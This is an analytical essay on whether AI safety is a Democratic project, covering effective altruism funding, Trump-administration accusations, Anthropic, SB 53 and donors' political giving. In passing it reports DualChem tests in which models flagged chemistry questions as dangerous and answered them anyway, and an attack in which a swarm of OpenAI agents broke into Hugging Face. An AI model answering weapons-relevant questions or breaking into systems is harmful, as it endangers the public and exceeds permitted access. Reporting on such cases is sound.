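# Is AI safety a Democratic project? The accusation, the evidence and the effects

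## What is the AI safety movement, and what would make it a partisan project?

The AI safety movement is a loose collection of researchers, nonprofits, funders and company staff who work to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. It began as a small research interest in the 2000s. By 2026 it had large donors, lobbyists and a presence inside the leading AI companies, and officials of the second Trump administration were describing it as a project of the American left. Testing that description requires knowing who these people are and what they ask for, and deciding what "partisan" means, since the word covers several different accusations.

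### What its members fear and ask for

The central fear is of misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Developers train a modern AI model on huge amounts of data and then test the result, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so they can be wrong about how it will act in a situation they never tried. Such an error is usually a nuisance in a chatbot, but if a system can write code, run computers and act for days without supervision, people might notice the error too late or be unable to shut the system down. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of the field called Open Philanthropy until 2025, considers extreme outcomes plausible. In a call for grant proposals that the Longterm Wiki reproduces, it lists "the permanent disempowerment or extinction of humanity by misaligned AI" among them, while granting that the extent of the risk is still under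 debate. Others in the movement worry more about misuse, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid.

"Doomer" is a mostly hostile name for someone who thinks advanced AI may cause a catastrophe, and critics tend to apply it to the whole movement. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, argues that doomers are a loud minority who put the chance of AI wiping out humanity above 50%, as in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Most people Olvera knows in the field work on narrower problems, such as cybersecurity, enforcing export controls on chips, or studying how models break. Olvera is a sympathetic insider describing acquaintances, so the real proportions are uncertain.

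Advocates mostly ask governments for testing, disclosure, liability and limits on development, and someone who wants testing may well oppose a pause. The case for testing is that nobody should have to take a company's word for what its product can do. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes this as a choice between "institutional faith" and "verifiable evidence". DualChem is one such test, built by the company Scale AI with a US government centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and it measures "uplift", the help a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows. Scale ran it on roughly 30 frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. They answered about half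 the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. The researchers were most surprised that models often flagged a question as potentially dangerous and then answered it anyway.

Disclosure means that companies publish their safety plans and test results and report serious incidents. In October 2023 Joe Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents emergency powers over industry, to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety test results to the government. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Other federal arrangements have been voluntary. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that leading companies agreed under Biden to share details of their models with the government, and that in September 2026 Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing" under a new pact without explaining how his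 administration would monitor it. Liability rules would make developers pay for damage their systems cause, which gives them a financial reason for caution even where officials have written no rule. Limits on development go furthest, and could include an international agreement to slow or stop it. Several prominent AI figures called for a slower pace in September 2026, and Trump rejected the idea within days.

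### Effective altruism

Much of the accusation concerns effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Effective altruists ask how many people a problem affects, whether anyone else is already working on it, and whether more money would help, and malaria nets do well on all three criteria.

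AI risk also does well, if one accepts the premises. A catastrophe would affect everyone alive, and in the early 2010s hardly anyone was working to prevent one, so an extra researcher or dollar could make a large difference. The case is stronger still for "longtermists", who hold that protecting future generations should be a top priority. The weak point is the probability, because no trial can measure the chance that a future technology escapes control the way one can measure how many deaths a net prevents. Anyone who puts that chance near zero will reach the opposite conclusion. Some effective altruists had doubts at first. The genetics researcher Nadav Brandes found the turn to AI "a little bit off-putting" before coming round to it, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

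Coefficient Giving, funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was still a young research lab. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) cites that grant, along with *Time* magazine's finding of deep EA ties among the early staff and funders of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Neither Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, nor his sister Daniela, its president, has identified as an effective altruist, but Daniela's husband, Holden Karnofsky, is a leading EA figure and works at the company. There are also smaller funders, including one listed in the *AI safety funder bulletin* that makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects. EA has always supported other causes as well, and Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective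 Altruism, told AFP that global health and development has for many years received much more money than AI.

Sam Bankman-Fried did the movement more damage than any politician has. He founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was EA's most famous donor until the exchange collapsed in November 2022. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later. His foundation closed, and the movement, which had grown steadily until 2022, had several bad years. People still associate it with him. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) points out that Manifund, an EA fundraising body, recently hired Caroline Ellison, the former head of Bankman-Fried's trading firm, who was also convicted of fraud.

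The socialist magazine Jacobin is not alone on the left in disliking EA. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, Timnit Gebru (2022), a former Google researcher, complained that the movement was steering AI research and feeding a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety. She had noticed that people who fear advanced AI often go to work at the companies that build it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which puzzles many outsiders. These people usually answer that careful people should be involved in building it. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes a debate among many factions rather than two sides. Critics like Gebru make it hard to place AI safety on a simple left-right line.

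EA and AI safety have also begun to separate. The safety field now has its own training programmes, and many newcomers join because they worry about AI, without any particular interest in EA. Facts about effective altruists are therefore unreliable evidence about people who work in AI safety.

### The Washington institutions

Presidents have made much of US federal AI policy by executive order, a written instruction to federal agencies that needs no vote in Congress. The next president can withdraw such an order, as Trump did with Biden's 2023 order. Trump also used an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), to change the term agencies use for AI. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) explains that agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in official communications.

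The government's main body for testing AI models has had three names. Biden's administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute (AISI) within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) described its job as being industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing. By late October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though NIST still describes its job in almost the same words. It has no permanent leader, and its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

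The White House adviser informally called the "AI czar" coordinates AI policy across agencies. The venture capitalist David Sacks was the first to hold the post under Trump. Another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, shaped Trump's AI action plan and was due to leave at the end of June 2026, according to *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026). The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* reports that the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, did most of the coordinating for about eight months. In October Trump gave the job to Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, who also leads a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (Duster, 2026).

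Election money moves through other channels, including super PACs and 501(c)(4) nonprofits. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them, and it must report its donors. A 501(c)(4), named after a section of the tax code, may do political work as long as that is not its main activity, and it need not publish its donors. A donor who wants privacy can give to the nonprofit, which can then give to the super PAC, and the public record will show only the nonprofit's name. Anthropic has given money to Public First Action, a nonprofit that favours AI regulation and has a super PAC for each party. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, back Leading the Future, a rival network of super PACs that favours light regulation.

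### Four meanings of "partisan"

Someone who calls the movement partisan may mean that most of its members lean left, that Democratic donors pay for it, that the Democratic Party or its officials direct it, or that its policies serve Democratic ends. Any of these could be true while the others are false.

Surveys, voter registration and donation records can show whether members lean left, but the result depends heavily on who counts as a member. The most readily available figure comes from a 2024 survey of effective altruists, in which 70% of respondents were left-leaning. Many effective altruists work on malaria or farm animals, and some have never been eligible to vote in an American election. A better test would sample people who work on AI risk in the United States and compare them with engineers of the same age and education who do not. Young graduates in San Francisco mostly vote Democratic,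 whatever their job. If safety staff vote like their colleagues on product teams, the lean comes from their profession and city and has little to do with AI safety. A representative sample that split about evenly between left and right would refute the claim that members lean left.

To test the claim about donors, an investigator has to trace grants back to the people who supplied the money and look up their political giving. Undisclosed gifts to 501(c)(4) groups make that record incomplete. Even a complete record would not settle the question, because a billionaire who supports Democratic candidates may also fund nonpartisan causes, such as malaria nets. Partisan conditions on grants would be stronger evidence, for instance if groups lost their funding after working with Republicans. Large sums from Republican donors, or from companies that fund both parties, would count against the claim.

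The accusation that the Democratic Party directs the movement is the most serious of the four and the hardest to prove. Good evidence would be messages in which Democratic officials set a group's strategy, or party money that paid for the group's campaigns at the party's request. Shared staff is weaker evidence, because an official who leaves a Democratic White House for an AI company may be carrying out the party's wishes or may just have taken the obvious next job. Influence can also run the other way, as when advocates persuade a president's aides to adopt a policy. EA has no leader or spokesperson through whom a party could command it, though a party could still control a particular organisation. The most useful evidence to look for is conflict with the party, because groups under its control would not fight Democratic officials who block safety bills, or spend money to elect Republicans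 who support those bills.

Whether the policies serve Democratic ends depends on their content and on what Republicans do with them in office. DualChem, a chemistry test for weapons risk, is a small piece of evidence that they don't. Scale and the government announced their partnership in February 2025, the month after Trump took office. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and the test came out in October 2026, so testing for weapons risk continued after the presidency changed parties. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, likewise took the survival of the AISI's core mission as a sign of bipartisan support, though he was writing for an advocacy group that wants such support to exist. A safety bill that also carried union rules or diversity requirements would be evidence of Democratic ends. Timing makes this harder to judge, because a policy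 associated with neither party in 2022 can look Democratic by 2026 merely because Republicans have turned against it.

White evangelical Protestants show that a group can lean heavily toward a party without being controlled by it. About four in five of them voted for Trump in each of his three presidential campaigns, a more lopsided figure than the one for effective altruists. Yet the Republican Party does not appoint their pastors or pay for their churches, and when Trump cut refugee admissions in 2017, World Relief, the humanitarian arm of the National Association of Evangelicals, publicly opposed him. Republican politicians depend on evangelicals' political lean, but that does not make the churches a Republican project in the sense of being directed by the party.

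Proving all four claims would not settle whether AI is dangerous. In September 2026 Trump told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that "the whole thing is a hoax". That is a claim about the technology, and donor lists cannot confirm it. The DualChem models answered risky chemistry questions, and how the people who wrote the test vote does not change that. Politics matters more when the evidence is a person's judgement, such as an estimate of the chance of extinction. In those cases it is reasonable to give less weight to agreement among people who share a social circle and funders, and likewise to reassurance from investors whose fortunes depend on AI.

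## Who says AI safety is a Democratic project, and what exactly do they claim?

Complaints that a few rich donors had bought influence over AI policy predate the second Trump administration, and some critics in 2023 blamed Silicon Valley. Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023), a post on a left-leaning finance blog, relayed reports that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had given the think tank RAND $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million for research on biosecurity. RAND's head, Jason Matheny, was a prominent effective altruist who had overseen technology policy in Biden's White House and had just joined the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board. The post contained much of the later accusation, including the Biden connection, but it complained that the network served big technology companies, while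 the Trump officials who took up the subject in October 2025 thought it served someone else.

### The quarrel over Jack Clark's essay

That month Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published a talk he had given at a conference in Berkeley. He called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* summarises the essay as calling for AI companies to be open about what they are building and to listen to people's fears. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, replied on X on 14 October that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve a company or industry. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that Sacks also held Anthropic "principally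 responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". He was complaining on behalf of startups, and neither remark mentions a political party.

Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, shared one of Sacks's posts the same week. He argued that the effective altruists and the AI safety lobby had traditionally been allies of the left and were angry about losing influence, according to Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. He also said an "AI safety industrial complex" was using its influence in California to "sneak in" rules that would bind every other state. His worry about California has a real basis, because a company that sells everywhere often finds it simplest to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. Saying that the lobby is allied with the left is a weaker charge than saying that the left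 controls it, since a lobby can choose its allies and drop them.

A couple of days after his first post, Sacks answered a Bloomberg column that said the administration was targeting Anthropic for its principles. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025), he wrote that the company's own strategy had been "to position itself consistently as a foe of the Trump administration". His claim had some basis, since Amodei had once likened Trump to a "feudal warlord" and Anthropic had opposed an administration-backed proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. But Republicans opposed that proposal too, and the Senate struck it from the budget bill by 99 votes to 1.

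Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and one of the Democratic Party's largest donors, defended Anthropic on 20 October, calling it "one of the good guys" along with Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. Hoffman is a partner at Greylock, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Sacks called him "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump" and said his endorsement was "all we needed to know". Elon Musk, who runs Anthropic's rival xAI, replied "Indeed". Sacks then said the real issue was Anthropic's "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states".

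Within a week, the argument had shifted from the burden on startups to a Democratic donor. Hoffman's praise is evidence that one such donor likes Anthropic and has a stake in it, but not that he shapes the company's policy, and it has no bearing on the researchers and nonprofits he never mentioned. He praised OpenAI in the same post, and OpenAI's president helps to fund Leading the Future, the super PAC network that opposes strict regulation.

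"Woke AI" is a poor description of the law in question, California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported. The law requires AI companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their safety protocols, and it does not regulate the opinions that models express. Amodei responded on 21 October with a statement that listed Anthropic's federal contracts and its support for Trump's AI action plan, and cited studies that had found no unusual political bias in its models. He also quoted Vice President JD Vance with approval and offered to work with "anyone of any political stripe".

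### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November Sacks extended his criticism from one company to the whole AI safety movement. He argued on X that Americans distrust AI because a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of donors and advocacy groups has spent "propaganda money" to frighten them. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, explains that Sacks was relying on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology and culture who has spent years tracing who pays for warnings about AI.

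Weiss-Blatt uses effective altruist funders' websites and public donation databases to add up their grants to organisations that work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse). Her Techdirt review of what she called the year of AI panic, *2023*, put the total at half a billion dollars since 2014, most of it from Open Philanthropy. She left out grants for more immediate problems such as privacy, fairness and jobs. By November 2025 her map of the funding had grown to hundreds of organisations and more than $1 billion. The main donors were Dustin Moskovitz, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried. She concluded that the movement was built from the top down and had no real grassroots.

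Weiss-Blatt is right that a few people supplied most of the money, and less hostile observers agree. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes how wealthy technology donors spent a decade and hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions to take the risk seriously, which produced trained people for AI labs, universities, think tanks and the federal government. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) puts Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety research at $336 million, which doesn't conflict with Weiss-Blatt's figure because it covers only one funder.

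The phrase "propaganda money" is much harder to defend, because the billion dollars paid for university labs and technical research as well as campaigns. A grant to study why a model deceives its users does nothing to turn the public against AI. These donors therefore spent at most a billion dollars on persuasion, and probably far less. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Fortune that the network was "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt suggest. The organisations on Weiss-Blatt's map share funders and vocabulary, but a shared funder does not prove that they coordinate. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson called the work it supports "thoughtful" and "nonpartisan".

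Sacks's evidence that the spending had worked was a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. That gap doesn't support him, because American pessimism isn't unusual among comparable countries. The same Ipsos polling found 40% in Canada and 36% in the Netherlands. Adelstein also pointed out that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not what these donors pay groups to warn about. The movement had also barely begun to address a mass audience. ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligent AI, drew just over 8,000 views for everything on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026, according to the Inquirer. It drew 1.6 million with a single paid collaboration in 2025, but advocates started buying attention on this scale too late to explain why Americans already disliked AI.

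Weiss-Blatt's map does not cover political parties. Using it to make an argument about Democrats requires data on the donors' political giving, and the Bull Moose Project, a pro-Trump policy group, published such an attempt in 2026. According to the New York Post's summary, quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a network centred on Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion and pledged $37.8 billion more, and had given over $611 million to candidates, "dark money" groups and AI safety organisations. Democrats made up 99.8% of the candidates. That percentage does not apply to the whole $611 million, which also includes grants to safety nonprofits. The $5.9 billion is several times any estimate of spending on AI safety, so it presumably includes the funders' other causes, such as global health.

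### Biden's former staff

On 1 March 2026 Sacks shifted his focus from donors to staff. He responded to an old clip in which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen claimed that Biden officials had planned to confine AI to a few companies under government control. "And guess where those Biden AI staffers went to work," Sacks wrote, and named Anthropic. The post drew nearly 60 million views, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a site run by the conservative Media Research Center.

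Two days earlier, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after a dispute about military use. Sacks gave a political explanation for this quarrel over contract terms, which was that Anthropic was resisting the administration because it employed people from the previous one. He did not say what these employees were doing for the Democratic Party. Anthropic had also hired senior officials from Trump's first administration, as Amodei had pointed out in October. It therefore seems more likely that the company was hiring for government experience than reserving jobs for Democrats, although the number and seniority of the hires on each side would matter.

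### September 2026

The accusation reached the president in September. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (PBS, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X on the 8th that he was leaving Anthropic because the two companies cared more about beating each other than about acting responsibly. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) counts at least four similar warnings from more senior people since 2023, but Coxon's drew more than 115 million views. On the 12th Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower development, independent oversight and an international agreement. He cited the July attack in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk endorsed the call to slow down.

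Trump blamed "negative forces" while in Ireland on the 13th. The next day, in a series of posts on Truth Social, he called the threat of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX" and said there was "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" that pleased only China, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that he compared the warnings to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments, and accused Democrats of stoking the panic. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and he accused "Dario (Anthropic!)" of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'". Trump offered no evidence that Democrats had started the alarm. A resignation, a hacking incident and an essay set it off, and none of them came from the party.

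Vance was milder, telling reporters on 15 September that AI carried risks and that the administration wanted to regulate it intelligently. But he felt "a little bit weird" about leading AI companies "begging the government to regulate them", and called this "a bit of a Trojan horse" (Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*). The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, also sided with Trump, while Democrats urged Congress to act (Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*).

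The Pentagon attacked the philosophy that week with the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". The slogan appeared on the X account of the department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, not that of the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth. Scribner quotes Michael, who is also an under secretary, telling Fox News that a "deep-rooted ideology" lay behind calls for AI safety and that it was "pretty dystopian". The slogan was part of a wider effort, which Gold (2026) describes in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, in which the administration used memes to promote AI and cast effective altruists as the enemy.

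Sacks had left the post of AI czar by the time the warnings spread. He and his co-hosts on the *All-In* podcast suggested that the warnings were a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, tied to election season and to the growing threat that open-source AI poses to the big laboratories. He also suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

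The evidence on that claim is mixed. Coxon told Axios, in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), that he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". People rarely give up that much money for a publicity stunt on behalf of the company they are leaving. But the technology publication Pirate Wires, citing anonymous sources, reported that a public relations firm for prominent safety advocates was booking his interviews, although he had said he was working with no outside organisation. SmokingJoe's *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026) copies the report to a conservative forum. One source said the firm had also booked interviews for Nate Soares, a well-known advocate, at the same time. If the sources are right, Coxon's denial was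 wrong and advocates had prepared to publicise his departure. That would not show that they arranged it, and Pirate Wires did not connect the firm to Anthropic or the Democratic Party.

A memo then circulated in the White House in the week of 21 September. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained it and report in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that the writer was a political adviser to Trump who does not work for the White House. The adviser claims that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". "Shrimp" refers to the movement's work on animal welfare. Under the label "the Anthropic knot", the memo lists the movement's ties to Dario and Daniela Amodei and to Daniela's husband. It also mentions abortion, veganism and civil rights for "digital minds", without tying any of them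 directly to Dario Amodei.

The family and funding ties are real, but the memo exaggerates when it places Amodei among the people who built effective altruism. He had no part in founding it at Oxford and says he is not a member. Curi and Caputo say the memo was drafted for Trump, and an official told them that aides had advised against a meeting months earlier because "Dario's a little too weird" for him.

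### How much of this is about Democrats?

The accusers say surprisingly little to show that AI safety is partisan. Of the four things that "partisan" might mean, they come closest to arguing that the movement's members lean left. Krishnan said roughly that, and Curi and Caputo found the same view in the White House, where people think Anthropic employs too many "Biden-era liberals, Democrats and strange Californians". The claim that Democratic donors pay for the movement rests on the Bull Moose report and on Hoffman's defense of a company his firm had invested in. The claim that the movement's policies serve Democratic ends rests on the line about "Woke AI" and blue states, which does not match what SB 53 requires.

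Only Trump and Sacks suggested that the party was doing anything like directing AI safety. Trump accused Democrats of stoking the panic, and Sacks and his co-hosts linked it to the election. Neither named a Democratic official who had given an instruction. Sacks's complaint about Biden's former staff also hints at party direction, but it concerns people who joined Anthropic after their party had lost power. Even if they all remained loyal Democrats, that would show at most that a Democratic network had influence inside one company.

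Other statements leave the Democrats out. Vance's Trojan horse remark expresses suspicion of companies. Michael and the memo's author attack effective altruism as dystopian, elitist or foreign to American values, and a source close to the administration called Amodei the embodiment of a "globalist approach to innovation". Conservative readers may conclude from the memo's list, which runs from abortion to veganism, that effective altruism is left-wing, and the memo's author probably meant them to. But some loyal Democrats make the same complaint about effective altruism. One Democratic donor who has invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs are "crazy" and "dangerous".

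Donation records can show whether effective altruists support Democrats, but whether their philosophy is un-American is a judgement about values that the records can't settle. When officials make both charges in the same week, people can easily take evidence for one as support for the other.

### Cynics or believers?

The accusers also disagree about motive. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of spreading fear as a commercial strategy to win rules that suit it. Michael described an ideology, and the memo described something like a cult. Members of a doomsday cult believe in the danger, unlike a company that exaggerates it for profit.

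The commercial argument is that a large AI company might sensibly ask for federal licensing, despite the cost, because it would protect the company from competitors. Suppose a developer needed a licence before releasing a powerful model, and the tests, lawyers and delay cost $50 million. A company with billions in revenue could pay that, but a startup with $20 million in the bank could not, so the startup would never enter the market.

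Sacks's claim that Anthropic supports regulation for profit, because it would protect the company from rivals, conflicts with Trump's argument. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". A law that would bankrupt Anthropic could not also be a way for it to profit, so the two men can both be right only if they are describing different laws.

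Sacks tried to reconcile the two motives on *All-In* on 27 March 2026, shortly after leaving the czar's post to co-chair the president's council of science advisers. He said Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime in Washington for chips and models", under which companies would need approval to release a model or sell advanced chips abroad. He accepted that the company's reasons might be ideological. "Regardless, I do think it is a form of regulatory capture," he said, according to MRC Free Speech America, because it helps the big companies and "creates moats" that keep newcomers out.

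On this definition, capture depends on who benefits, whatever the motive, and the idea has a respectable history. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how Baptists supported bans on Sunday liquor sales out of conviction while bootleggers supported them for profit. Anthropic could likewise be sincere and still end up with rules that shut out its rivals. But to rely on this definition, Sacks has to stop calling the warnings "fear-mongering", which implies deliberate exaggeration. His remaining claim is a prediction that licensing would harm competition. That is a reasonable worry about some proposals, and one can test it by looking at what compliance would cost and whom a bill exempts, but it isn't specific to Democrats. Sacks himself called it a "philosophical objection", but six months later he was making claims about intentions again when he spoke of an orchestrated resignation.

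Anthropic's record fits neither motive neatly. Amodei says the company did not support SB 53 until the bill exempted all but the biggest laboratories. A chief executive's account of his own motives deserves skepticism, but the revenue threshold is in the law, and a company that wanted to burden startups would have wanted them included. Anthropic's draft for a federal law, which Politico published in October 2026, reflects less well on the company. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, finds it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress. He argues that the draft might make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. To Hashim, this looks like Anthropic putting business interests ahead of safety.

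Such a bill would count as capture in the ordinary sense of a company writing its own rules, but it is nearly the opposite of the strict licensing that Sacks said Anthropic wanted. Safety advocates widely criticised it, which is also evidence against treating the company and the movement as one group. A person can believe that AI is dangerous and still prefer gentle rules for their own employer, and the draft is consistent with both.

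People on the left also worry about regulatory capture. Noah (2026), in the liberal magazine The New Republic, called Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but also warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI (*There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*). Someone can therefore accept all of Sacks's economic argument and conclude that Congress should write stricter rules without the companies' help.

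### What the accusers stand to gain

Sacks co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures, and light regulation benefits people who invest in startups. He and the firm say they have sold large parts of their AI and cryptocurrency holdings. In July 2025, however, Craft invested $22 million in Vultron, which makes AI tools for federal contractors. Vultron's press release mentioned that the White House's AI adviser had co-founded Craft, Gizmodo reported. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, later wrote to ask whether Sacks had exceeded the 130 days his part-time government post allowed.

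Others have similar stakes. Andreessen's firm invests in AI startups and helps to fund Leading the Future. Nvidia, whose chief executive Jensen Huang agreed with Trump that the alarm was excessive, would lose chip sales in a slowdown. Technology shares slipped on the morning of Trump's posts. Build American AI, an advocacy group tied to Leading the Future, has run a $10 million campaign for a single national AI policy. A marketing agency working for the group offered influencers $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's progress in AI as a threat, according to a Wired report that Pixel Envy quotes. The group is using donors' money to try to shape public opinion, which is what Sacks accuses the "doomers" of doing. The Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, to which Trump gave $1 million.

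Republicans had an electoral reason to press the charge before the midterms. The Washington Post reported on 13 September that Democrats were attacking Trump for resisting regulation, according to 凤凰网's *万斯称AI公司主动寻求监管像“特洛伊木马”，特朗普拒绝放缓AI发展* (2026). That attack does less damage to Republican candidates if voters believe Democrats invented the problem. Sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's surrogates saw Amodei as an easy foil because of his politics. But electoral advantage cannot be the whole explanation, because Trump had favoured fast AI development since the start of his term.

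404 Media thought the capture argument would be "far more compelling" from someone other than Sacks and Musk, who had found a better way to influence regulation by working for the president. That is a fair point about hypocrisy, but it does not make the capture argument false. Interests also do not predict very reliably what people will say. Musk was running a competitor to Anthropic in both years, yet he sided with Sacks against it in 2025 and with Amodei in September 2026. Anyone who dismisses Sacks because of Craft Ventures would also have to dismiss Hoffman because of Greylock and Amodei because of Anthropic.

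An accuser's motive should matter more when the accusation rests on the accuser's word. Sacks's claim that someone orchestrated a resignation is one example, and unnamed officials' remarks about Amodei's character are another. Motive should matter less for Weiss-Blatt's totals, because she built them from published grants that her critics can add up themselves. It should also matter less for claims about campaign contributions, which federal law requires candidates and super PACs to disclose.

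## Which party gets the money of AI safety's funders and staff?

AI safety's largest funders are Democratic donors, according to federal disclosures. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who supply most of Coefficient Giving's money, have given well over $100 million to elect Democrats since 2016, and even hostile researchers have found no gifts from Moskovitz to Republicans. Other funders and employees are harder to classify, partly because some of the best-known statistics include the wrong people or the wrong kind of money.

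### Moskovitz and Tuna

The couple's first large political gifts came in the 2016 election. Moskovitz gave about $18.5 million and Tuna $7.9 million to political causes that year, according to InfluenceWatch, the conservative Capital Research Center's database. Inside Philanthropy's *Nine Wealthy Donors Who Were Major Players in the Most Expensive Election* (2020) reports a similar figure, more than $24 million to elect Hillary Clinton and support other Democrats. LittleSis, which tracks the connections of wealthy people, lists $6 million from Moskovitz to Priorities USA Action, a Democratic super PAC, and $4.5 million to a League of Conservation Voters fund.

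In 2020 Moskovitz gave more than $40 million to support Joe Biden, according to Capital Research Center's *Left-Wing Billionaire Dustin Moskovitz*. Much of it went to Future Forward, a super PAC that saved its television advertising for the end of the campaign. Fox Business' *Facebook co-founder helps bankroll Silicon Valley anti-Trump ad blitz* reported that he gave the group at least $22 million in about six weeks that autumn.

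Dustin Moskovitz gave $50.7 million in the 2024 election. Newser's *The Top 10 Donors in the 2024 Election* (2025) reports that he ranked ninth among American donors, according to OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that compiles federal records. Marc Andreessen, whose firm now helps fund the campaign against strict AI rules, came tenth with $42.4 million, and Elon Musk came first with $291.5 million. OpenSecrets classed only two of the ten, Moskovitz and Michael Bloomberg, as solidly Democratic or liberal.

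*The $43 Billion Machine*, a report by the pro-Trump policy group Bull Moose Project, puts Moskovitz's political donations at $135 million, all of it to Democrats. That figure is plausible, since Capital Research Center counted more than $74 million to Democratic-aligned committees by 2022, and his 2024 gifts bring the total to about $125 million.

Moskovitz gives mostly in presidential years. Of the $74 million he gave up to 2022, he gave all but roughly $15 million in 2016 and 2020. Donald Trump was the Republican candidate in all three elections on which Moskovitz spent heavily, so opposition to Trump explains the pattern better than AI does. AI was not an issue in the 2016 campaign, and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) did not make its $30 million grant to OpenAI until 2017.

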